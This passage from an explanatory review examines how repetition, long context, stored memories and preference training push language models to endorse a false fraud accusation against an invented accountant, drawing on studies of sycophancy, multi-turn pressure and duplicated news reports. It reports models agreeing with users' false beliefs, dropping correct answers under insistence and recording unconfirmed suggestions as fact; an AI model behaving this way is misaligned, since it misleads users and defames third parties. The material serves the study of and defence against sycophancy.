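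The researchers ran this for every statement with ten different sets of surrounding posts, three times each, and separately for ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest. They tested three of the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much the sampling varies, and GPT-5-nano at one. This produced 336,000 ratings, of which they discarded 155. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones, after statistical adjustment for differences between statements and feeds:

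| Rating | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

Gemma and Qwen had almost identical results on the truth scale but differed on the other three. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, most of all for importance. A model that rates anything familiar more highly will also rate it as truer, so Bouleimen and colleagues class Qwen's result as mere exposure rather than illusory truth. They class Gemma's as illusory truth because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not rise, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on the other scales fell.

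The case for Gemma is weaker because its ratings rose on all four scales, whereas people's rose only for truth. The researchers also fitted a simpler regression, which estimates the effect for a statement that Gemma rated 4 when it was new. At the higher temperature, the estimated rise was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so Gemma's effect was not specific to truth for such statements.

The same regression shows that repetition raised the truth ratings of the least credible statements most. A statement that Gemma rated 2 for truth when it was new would gain about 1.6 points, while one it rated 6 would gain only 0.1. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean. The model has little reason to find the accusation against Ellison true or false, so its rating would probably start near the middle of the scale and could then rise by almost a point.

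The study compared statements shown five times with statements not shown, and the models did not rate the posts shown once, so it is unclear whether the first appearance has most of the effect, as Hassan and Barber found in people. The models' own comments also stayed in the context, so a model that had shared a statement five times may partly have been following its own earlier behaviour. The surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the differences between statements, while the combination of repetition, scale and model explained 6%.

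#### What reinforcement learning could change

Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions shape a model's response to repetition more than its size or family does. Their experiment cannot show which stage of training is responsible, because the four models differ in many ways and none of them is a base model. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning at least gives a prediction. If $\Delta LL_n$ is the log-likelihood gap when the prompt contains $n$ repetitions of the false claim, and $d_n$ is the reward of the true answer minus that of the false one for this prompt, then

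$$(\Delta LL_n - \Delta LL_0)_{\text{after}} = (\Delta LL_n - \Delta LL_0)_{\text{before}} + \beta\,(d_n - d_0).$$

If the reward favours the true answer equally in both prompts, the last term is zero and the repeated-exposure effect stays the same size. For example, if five repetitions lower the gap from +1 to −0.5, training with β = 1 and a reward difference of 2 changes these values to +3 and +1.5. The true answer is then more likely in both cases, but repetition still lowers the gap by 1.5, and more repetitions might reverse the answer again. The effect would shrink only if the reward favoured the true answer more strongly when the prompt repeats the false claim. It would grow if raters preferred answers that agree with an insistent user.

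### Long conversations and long documents

Ordinary conversations rarely repeat one sentence word for word; more often, arguments and related material accumulate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again.

In the discussions, one model debated another or tried to persuade it over ten rounds. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, chosen because one model had accepted them and another had refused. The reading tests used 51 survey questions about politics and texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. In the research condition, the model searched for material on the same subjects itself. The table shows how often the models changed their stated position, in percent:

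| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Most changes in the models' stated positions came within the first few rounds of persuasion, but changes in their behavior, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept growing as the conversation went on. Research had a small effect, possibly because the research agent mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text entered the context.

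Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular facts in the texts caused the changes. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases with the original conservative texts and in 83% to 90% with the blanked versions. They conclude that the overall slant of a text matters more than specific information in it. However, they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed some of the passages that changed the model's position.

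These percentages do not measure the effect of repetition alone. A debate adds new arguments, unlike a fifth restatement of the accusation against Ellison, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind on a moral dilemma after hearing them. Still, the reading results suggest that a user who uploads a long, hostile file about accountants at Ellison's firm might shift the model's answer about her, even if few sentences in it mention her.

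### A model's own earlier errors

Suppose a model has wrongly written that Ellison committed fraud, and the user asks how long she spent in prison. The false claim is now in the conversation twice, stated in the model's reply and implied by the user's question. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes how uncorrected mistakes by the user or the model narrow the range of later answers and lead the model to repeat those mistakes. In most of its tests, performance kept falling as the conversation grew longer.

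An unsupported claim can also make the next claim in the same answer more likely to be unsupported. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to lack support if the previous claim did too. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which suggests that difficult topics alone don't explain it.

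An earlier error makes more difference in larger models. Chakrabarti describes them as less reliable for this reason, but the figures do not quite support that, because the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smallest model even after an error. After a supported claim, the next one lacked support 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

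Later errors are also harder to detect. One common check samples several continuations and measures how much they differ in meaning, since guessed answers tend to vary. In Chakrabarti's tests, this measure was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. Once a model has written that Ellison committed fraud, it may therefore give the same invented prison sentence across samples, and the check could miss the error.

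Reasoning before each answer may make models less likely to repeat errors from earlier in a conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models performing long tasks made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models did no better. But Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed accurate at the hundredth turn regardless of how many errors the context contained. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train such reasoning, so that training may have weakened the effect of repetition here. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of the extra text the models write before they answer.

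Models do not always repeat their mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026) counted incorrect references in conversations about research questions. GPT-5 gave 299 in its first replies and repeated only 16 of them in later turns. The follow-up questions often gave it no reason to cite the same work again, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when a user keeps asking about one accusation.

### Memory that carries a claim forward

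These effects normally end with the conversation, unless the chatbot has a memory. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can save statements from earlier conversations as short texts and add them to the instructions at the start of later ones. A claim that a user repeated five times may return as a single line in every later conversation, with no sign of where it came from.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models use such memories by pairing each set of 4 to 16 memories with a new question. In 200 cases, the question was neutral and the memories included a belief or attribute of the user that should not have affected the answer. The memories distorted the median model's answers in 97% of these cases. In another 200 cases, the memories concerned an unrelated area of the user's life, and the median failure rate was 53%.

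Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and kept the most effective. The test also covered opinions and personal details more than accusations against third parties. But it shows that a stored belief can affect an answer even when the user does not mention it again. If the memory contains "The user's former accountant, Mara Ellison, is a fraudster", a neutral request to compare local accountants could produce a warning about her.

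Saving a statement to memory can also change its meaning. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored memories of two AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after they had made proposals that users never answered. Of the unanswered proposals that the memory kept, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information. For example, an assistant might suggest that a news story about a convicted accountant could refer to Ellison, and the user might ignore it. If the memory records the suggestion as a fact, later conversations will start from a claim that neither the assistant nor the user made.

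A memory system that receives corrections also has to decide which of two conflicting entries to trust. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes a true update, such as a new address, from a later false statement that should not replace a stable fact. A rule that always prefers the latest entry would update the address correctly but would also let a new rumour overwrite an earlier note that Ellison has no conviction. The systems the paper tested had different weaknesses across these types of conflict.

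A memory entry lasts until the user or the product removes it, and it normally affects only that user's conversations. The claim reaches other users if the developer puts it into the weights by training on saved conversations or on ratings of them. Someone can find out which has happened by asking about Ellison several times in new conversations with memory and web search switched off. If the accusation disappears, it probably came from the earlier context or a stored entry, and deleting that text should remove it. If the accusation keeps coming back, the model either has learned it or is fabricating it, and the user can't remove it by deleting text.

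## Why reward learning can favour agreement with a user who insists

Suppose a user has written five times that Mara Ellison has a conviction for fraud and now asks the model to confirm it. The repetition has already made the model more likely to state the accusation, partly because models copy from their context. Reinforcement learning can increase that likelihood further if answers that agree with the user earn a higher reward. Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy, whether the user states the belief outright or only implies it, for example by asking how long Ellison spent in prison.

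### How a reward turns into more agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues give each possible answer $y$ an indicator $A(y)$, which is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. The indicator does not depend on whether the belief is true, so they count agreement as sycophancy only on prompts where the belief is false. The average of $A$ over the model's answers is the probability that the model agrees with the user.

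Under the penalised objective, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's answers. The new probability of agreement is therefore $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old one gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]}{Z} - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z},$$

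where all the averages are over the starting policy. This is the paper's covariance theorem. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ than other answers. The same formula works for any other feature of an answer, such as its length.

Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the answers fall into two groups. Let $p_1$ be the starting probability of agreeing and $p_0$ the probability of not agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group. Then

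$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0.$$

Suppose the model would agree that Ellison has a conviction with probability 0.30 and otherwise correct the user. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0.5, and β = 1. Then $m_1 = e \approx 2.718$, $m_0 = e^{0.5} \approx 1.649$ and $Z \approx 1.970$, so the change is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 \times (2.718 - 1.649)}{1.970} \approx 0.114.$$

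After training, the model agrees with probability 0.414.

If the user makes the same charge against a well-documented politician, and the model starts out agreeing with probability 0.01, the same rewards raise that probability by only 0.006. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.65 in both cases, but this makes little difference to an answer the model almost never gives. With these rewards, the probability of agreement rises most, by 0.124, when it starts at about 0.44. The effect is therefore largest where the model is unsure, as it is about most private people.

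Repetition can move a prompt into this range. If the model agrees with probability 0.01 when a user first mentions the accusation and 0.30 after five insistent repetitions, training widens the difference in probability from 0.29 to about 0.40, even though the reward is the same for both prompts.

When β is small, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\,p_1\,p_0\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0),$$

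where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the two groups. Their difference is called the mean reward gap. In the Ellison example it is 0.5, and the approximation gives an increase of 0.105, close to the exact 0.114.

The outcome of strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on average scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.3, and the tenth, a warm and fluent one, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.03 less than corrections. If the model starts out agreeing at a rate of 0.30, weak optimisation (β = 0.1) lowers that rate very slightly, but β = 1 raises it to 0.34 and β = 4 to 0.95. A developer who checked only average scores would expect this reward to discourage sycophancy.

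### How raters create the gap

Raters create the reward gap when they compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. Comparing two agreeing answers or two correcting answers cannot create it. Shapira and colleagues show that the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly and the reward model has enough data. The gap of 0.5 in the Ellison example requires raters to choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

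The learned reward can favour correction on average even if most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs. In the tenth, the agreeing answer contains an obvious absurdity, and they reject it 99% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is then about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices only roughly, a positive average still guarantees that the reward favours agreement on average, provided the average log-odds is large enough compared with the error.

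Raters may prefer agreement to a correct answer because they find it more supportive or polite, even when they do not share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2024), who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also hold the same false belief, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but the Ellison case shows why it is plausible, because a user who has insisted five times that Ellison is a fraudster is a poor judge of an answer that denies it.

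OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is consistent with this mechanism. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of such accounts, the behaviour arose because post-training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. The measurements on open reward models are more useful for judging how common the problem is, because OpenAI's explanation covers only one product and was given after the event.

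### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, including some about common misconceptions, and added pressure from a user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to stay factual, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

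The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was slightly larger when the user disputed the first answer, and it was similar across question sets and reward models. All these questions had known answers. A reward model has even less information about Ellison, so it might do worse on her case, although the study did not include questions about private people.

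They then tested whether the gap predicts what happens under stronger optimisation, using best-of-N selection on a fine-tuned model's answers. As the number of attempts grew, agreement rose on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selecting by a reward should favour whatever that reward scores highly, so the result mainly shows that gaps measured on answers written to order also apply to answers a model writes freely.

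A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version across the full set of prompts. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because the overall change also depends on how far apart the rewards for agreeing and correcting are on each prompt, and on how unsure the model was before PPO training.

### Agreement that was there before preference training

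A reward can only amplify agreement that the model already shows, and much of that agreement may come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models. One test challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer. Another measured how often the model sided with the user's stated opinion, with 50% being neutral.

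| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
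| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

A third test examined whether advice flattered the user. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

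Their results do not contradict the covariance theorem, which predicts an increase only where the reward favours agreement. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the comparisons favoured agreement. The fine-tuning data had a similar level of sycophancy, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Another model had generated much of that data, and such models have often had preference training themselves. Some of the agreement learned in fine-tuning might therefore come from the raters whose preferences trained that earlier model.

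The largest late increase in the table came from Olmo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. A reward for correct answers to mathematics or programming problems does not directly grade opinions, so it does not prevent this kind of side effect. These three models are small, and the commercial models that most people use may have developed differently.

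### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the Ellison example, this penalty is 0.5. Agreement and correction then both score 0.5, and the model agrees with probability 0.30, as it did before training. The resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, so it should keep as much as possible of what the model learned from the reward. But the penalty doesn't reduce the model's original tendency to agree. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before reinforcement learning begins, a developer would need a larger penalty or better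 fine-tuning data to reduce it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their own penalty in training.

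In practice, the penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. Suppose a detector misses one in five of the answers that accuse Ellison. The missed answers keep their reward of 1, while all other answers score 0.5. Agreement then rises from 0.30 to 0.33 with β = 1, but to 0.49 with β = 4, because stronger training makes the missed answers much more likely.

For example, a model could say that it cannot confirm Ellison's conviction and then recommend an accountant "with a clean record". *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) gives a judge model instructions that draw fine distinctions. Under these instructions, a polite opening such as "I understand why you might think that" does not count as sycophancy if a correction follows, but "You are right" often does, even when the rest of the answer explains why the user is wrong. A change of subject or a refusal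 falls into a third category.

The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false. A developer who had established that the user's belief about Ellison was false could reward the correct answer instead. Applying the penalty to every user claim would remove the need to check each one, but would also discourage the model from accepting true claims.

### Pressure over several turns

An insistent user gives the model several chances to give in. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. The user then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns.

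After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate check kept out of the conversation, because a model may reject a claim in its written reply and still give a different answer to the question. The table shows how often each model switched from the right answer to the wrong one within four turns, with the average turn of the switch in brackets. Some of these averages are above four, so they evidently include answers that never changed and are useful only for comparing models.

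| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% (4.8) | 57.1% (3.2) | 11.8% (5.3) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 42.1% (3.3) | 71.2% (2.1) | 38.9% (3.8) |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 39.3% (4.2) | 82.8% (2.1) | 80.4% (2.4) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 54.7% (3.2) | 87.3% (1.5) | 92.8% (1.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% (1.5) | 95.3% (1.3) | 54.5% (3.4) |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 95.7% (1.3) | 98.5% (1.1) | 95.3% (1.4) |

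Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model yielded more often than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in training matter more than size, and that more extensive alignment training might make larger models more likely to agree with users. They did not compare training stages, so this explanation is untested.

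At the end, the researchers asked the question once more without any new persuasion and found no further changes. This is a useful check on the method, but the false claims were still in the context, so it does not show that a model would give the wrong answer in a new conversation.

One of the four styles of persuasion was bare repetition, in which the user stated the same belief four times without an argument. The published tables average its results with those for appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. But all four styles began with the bare claim, and any arguments came only from the second turn. In Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the changes in its answers came at the first turn, before the user had repeated or argued anything.

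#### Repetition without an argument

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, report restatement separately. They tested 11 models that accept pictures on 920 questions about images, all of which every model had answered correctly. In the restatement condition, the user insisted that the wrong answer was true without giving a reason. The other conditions added a logical argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. The table shows how often models still gave the right answer after one message:

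| Model | Restatement | Logic | Expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

Insistence alone was therefore enough to change many answers. GPT-4o changed its answers far more often in response to insistence than to any argument, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition works especially well on commercial models, perhaps because they are trained to follow instructions, but this was true of only two of the four they tested. GPT-4o may have been able to check an argument about a picture and reject it, but it could not do the same with an argument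 about Ellison's past unless it had other information about her.

Later rounds had less effect, with accuracy usually falling by less than 10% after the second round. This looks similar to human truth ratings, where the first exposure had most of the effect. But the researchers stopped pressing a question once the model gave the wrong answer, so later rounds included only questions on which it had kept the right answer.

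Other evidence suggests that persistence makes models more likely to abandon correct answers. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), on questions they could reliably answer, all three models gave in to wrong opinions more often over several rounds than after one. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that every model tested eventually endorsed a false claim or suspended judgment on it, typically within three to eight turns. The researchers varied their challenges and looked for at least one successful path, so this result does not show how often an ordinary user would succeed by repeating one sentence.

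A model that resists at first can still yield later. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model corrected the belief that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, held to its correction through three rounds of pushback, then accepted the belief on the fifth turn. Once a model has yielded, it often keeps agreeing in later turns, according to SycEval, a 2025 study summarised in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026). The user could then cite the model's own words as further support.

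#### Which part of the message matters

A user who insists usually both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated these two actions in conversations about short factual questions with open models. Asking again, or telling the model it was right, almost never corrected a wrong answer. Supplying the correct answer did so at least four times as often in every full-size model and set of questions Tran retained. Supplying a plausible wrong answer changed many correct ones. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", correct answers became unstable, but wrong ones seldom became right.

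In one test, Tran took 81 wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had repeated when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. So if a model has learned the accusation against Ellison, asking the same question several times is unlikely to remove it. Telling the model that she has no conviction may work, but the corrected answer is weak evidence, because a user who believes the opposite could probably change it back.

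Tran's distinction partly disappears in Ellison's case, because the question of whether she has a conviction has only two definite answers. A user who says "that's wrong" has therefore already implied which one they want.

There is little direct evidence on claims about named people. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another of false facts. Models that chose their own approach mostly repeated themselves and had little success, but they did better when told to use repetition deliberately. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resists false claims about real individuals even against many arguments. Their example is a claim that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich, which GPT-4o did accept when the message came from a supposed scholar. This single, harmless example is very weak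 evidence of how a model would respond to an accusation of fraud.

### When the user may be right

A user may know things about Ellison that the model does not, perhaps from attending a trial or working in the same office. A model that never changed its answer would be of little use to that user. It would also reject Ellison's own correction if it had learned the accusation in training.

Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for how much a user's claim should change the model's estimate. Suppose the model puts the chance of a conviction at 1%, and people make such a claim 50 times as often when it is true as when it is false. One statement from the user should then raise the chance to about 34%. A second statement from the same user should add almost nothing, since someone who believes the claim will repeat it whether or not it is true. If the model wrongly treated the second statement as an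 independent report, the chance would jump to 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that gives some weight to a user's claim should not give way merely because the user repeats it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is mostly an excess of the otherwise useful ability to learn from context. They gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), adding a statement that endorsed a wrong answer. The models followed such statements from many sources, and followed apparently credible sources more often than the user. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy, the models followed more accurate sources more often. If the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed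 their answer usually switched to the source's.

The researchers also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This weakens the idea that models agree strategically to please whoever will see the answer. It is still consistent with the covariance theorem, because a reward can strengthen a habit of agreement without giving the model any aim of pleasing the user.

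Reducing sycophancy can make a model stubborn. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to accept suggestions from these sources.

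Sycophancy and learning from reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two open models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and kept about the same general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. The researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from those sources, and about a third of them were also in the sycophancy set. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two sets were related but far from identical. Training might therefore be able to reduce sycophancy while preserving more of the models' ability to learn from reliable sources.

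#### How tests tell the two apart

Many tests use questions with known answers and record whether the model switches to a right or a wrong answer. SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used for their rebuttals, calls a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. These labels are easy to assign, but they depend only on whether the answers are correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue for judging a change by the evidence the model had at the time. A user's unsupported claim may happen to be true, and a normally reliable source may be wrong.

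A test also has to separate deference from ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that the model judges correctly on its own, because a model that doesn't know the answer may accept a false claim when it has nothing to check it against. This makes the measurement cleaner but excludes most questions about private people, so a model could do very well on such a test and still accept the accusation against Ellison at once.

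A better test for her case would use invented people, some with criminal convictions and some without, and separately vary how often the user makes a claim and what evidence they provide. A good model would change its answer when the user pastes in an authentic court judgment, but not when they only repeat the accusation.

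## How models count repeated reports in retrieved documents

Many chat systems search the web before the model answers. A search for Mara Ellison might bring all ten passages about her into the context. The five accusations among them could come from separate investigations, unlike five messages from one user. The model's answer should depend on whether the accusations are independent.

### What a repeated report is worth

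Suppose that reports are right 65% of the time and that the claim starts out as likely to be true as false. One report in its favour makes it 65% likely to be true. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, so three of them give a probability of

$$\frac{0.65^3}{0.65^3 + 0.35^3} \approx 0.865.$$

Three copies of one report leave the probability that its claim is true at 0.65, because the second and third copies would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

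If all seven definite passages about Ellison are independent, the two denials cancel two of the five accusations, and the remaining three again give a probability of 0.865. If four of the accusations are copies of the fifth, that leaves one accusation against two denials, and the probability falls to 0.35. Both figures assume even odds at the start, which is harsh on Ellison. If only 1% of accountants had such a conviction, the seven independent reports would raise the probability to only 6%.

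Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. If two journalists interview the same witness, each may notice something the other missed, but both will repeat the witness's mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The average of $k$ reports, each with error variance $v$, then has variance $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$, while the average of $n$ independent reports has variance $v/n$. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reports that the $k$ reports are worth:

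$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Three reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are worth about 1.9 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, no number of reports is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this loss of information in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, mainly for normally distributed errors. The formula assumes normally distributed errors with equal variance and the same correlation between every pair of reports.

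These assumptions suit estimates of a quantity, such as a firm's revenue, better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone was convicted. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for one yes-or-no model of reports that share a source. At 65% reliability and a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

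Nobody can reliably tell how correlated reports are from their text alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two reports that agree. When each report is 65% reliable, the right probability for their shared claim is 0.65 if one is a copy of the other and 0.775 if they are independent. The reports can look identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only their text gives the same probability for both and is off by at least 0.06 in one of them.

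The error grows quickly with more reports. Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos, then combined the estimates with a formula that treated them as independent. With one estimate, the formula's 95% interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates, each from a different memo, the figure was 93%, so the error came from sharing a memo, not from the number of estimates.

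### How often news outlets copy one another

The five accusations against Ellison could easily have come from the same source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for overlapping text and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out the matching articles for many copies.

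The researchers examined 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets carried the same news agency story, and in 40 they belonged to the same owner. Another 22 pairs contained syndicated material and 8 reproduced a press release. The software had wrongly linked 27 pairs because they shared text such as login pages, but removing such text left the overall share at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels for these pairs, and two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the assistant's labels.

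### Do models treat copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as that one of them was born in Lima. Four models judged whether each claim was true after reading one or more reports from invented outlets. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. A model that gave copies no weight would answer the same way after reading three copies of a report as after reading one.

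| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| 3 copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| 5 copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| 10 copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| 3 different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 copies and a one-source note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
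| 10 copies and a one-source note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

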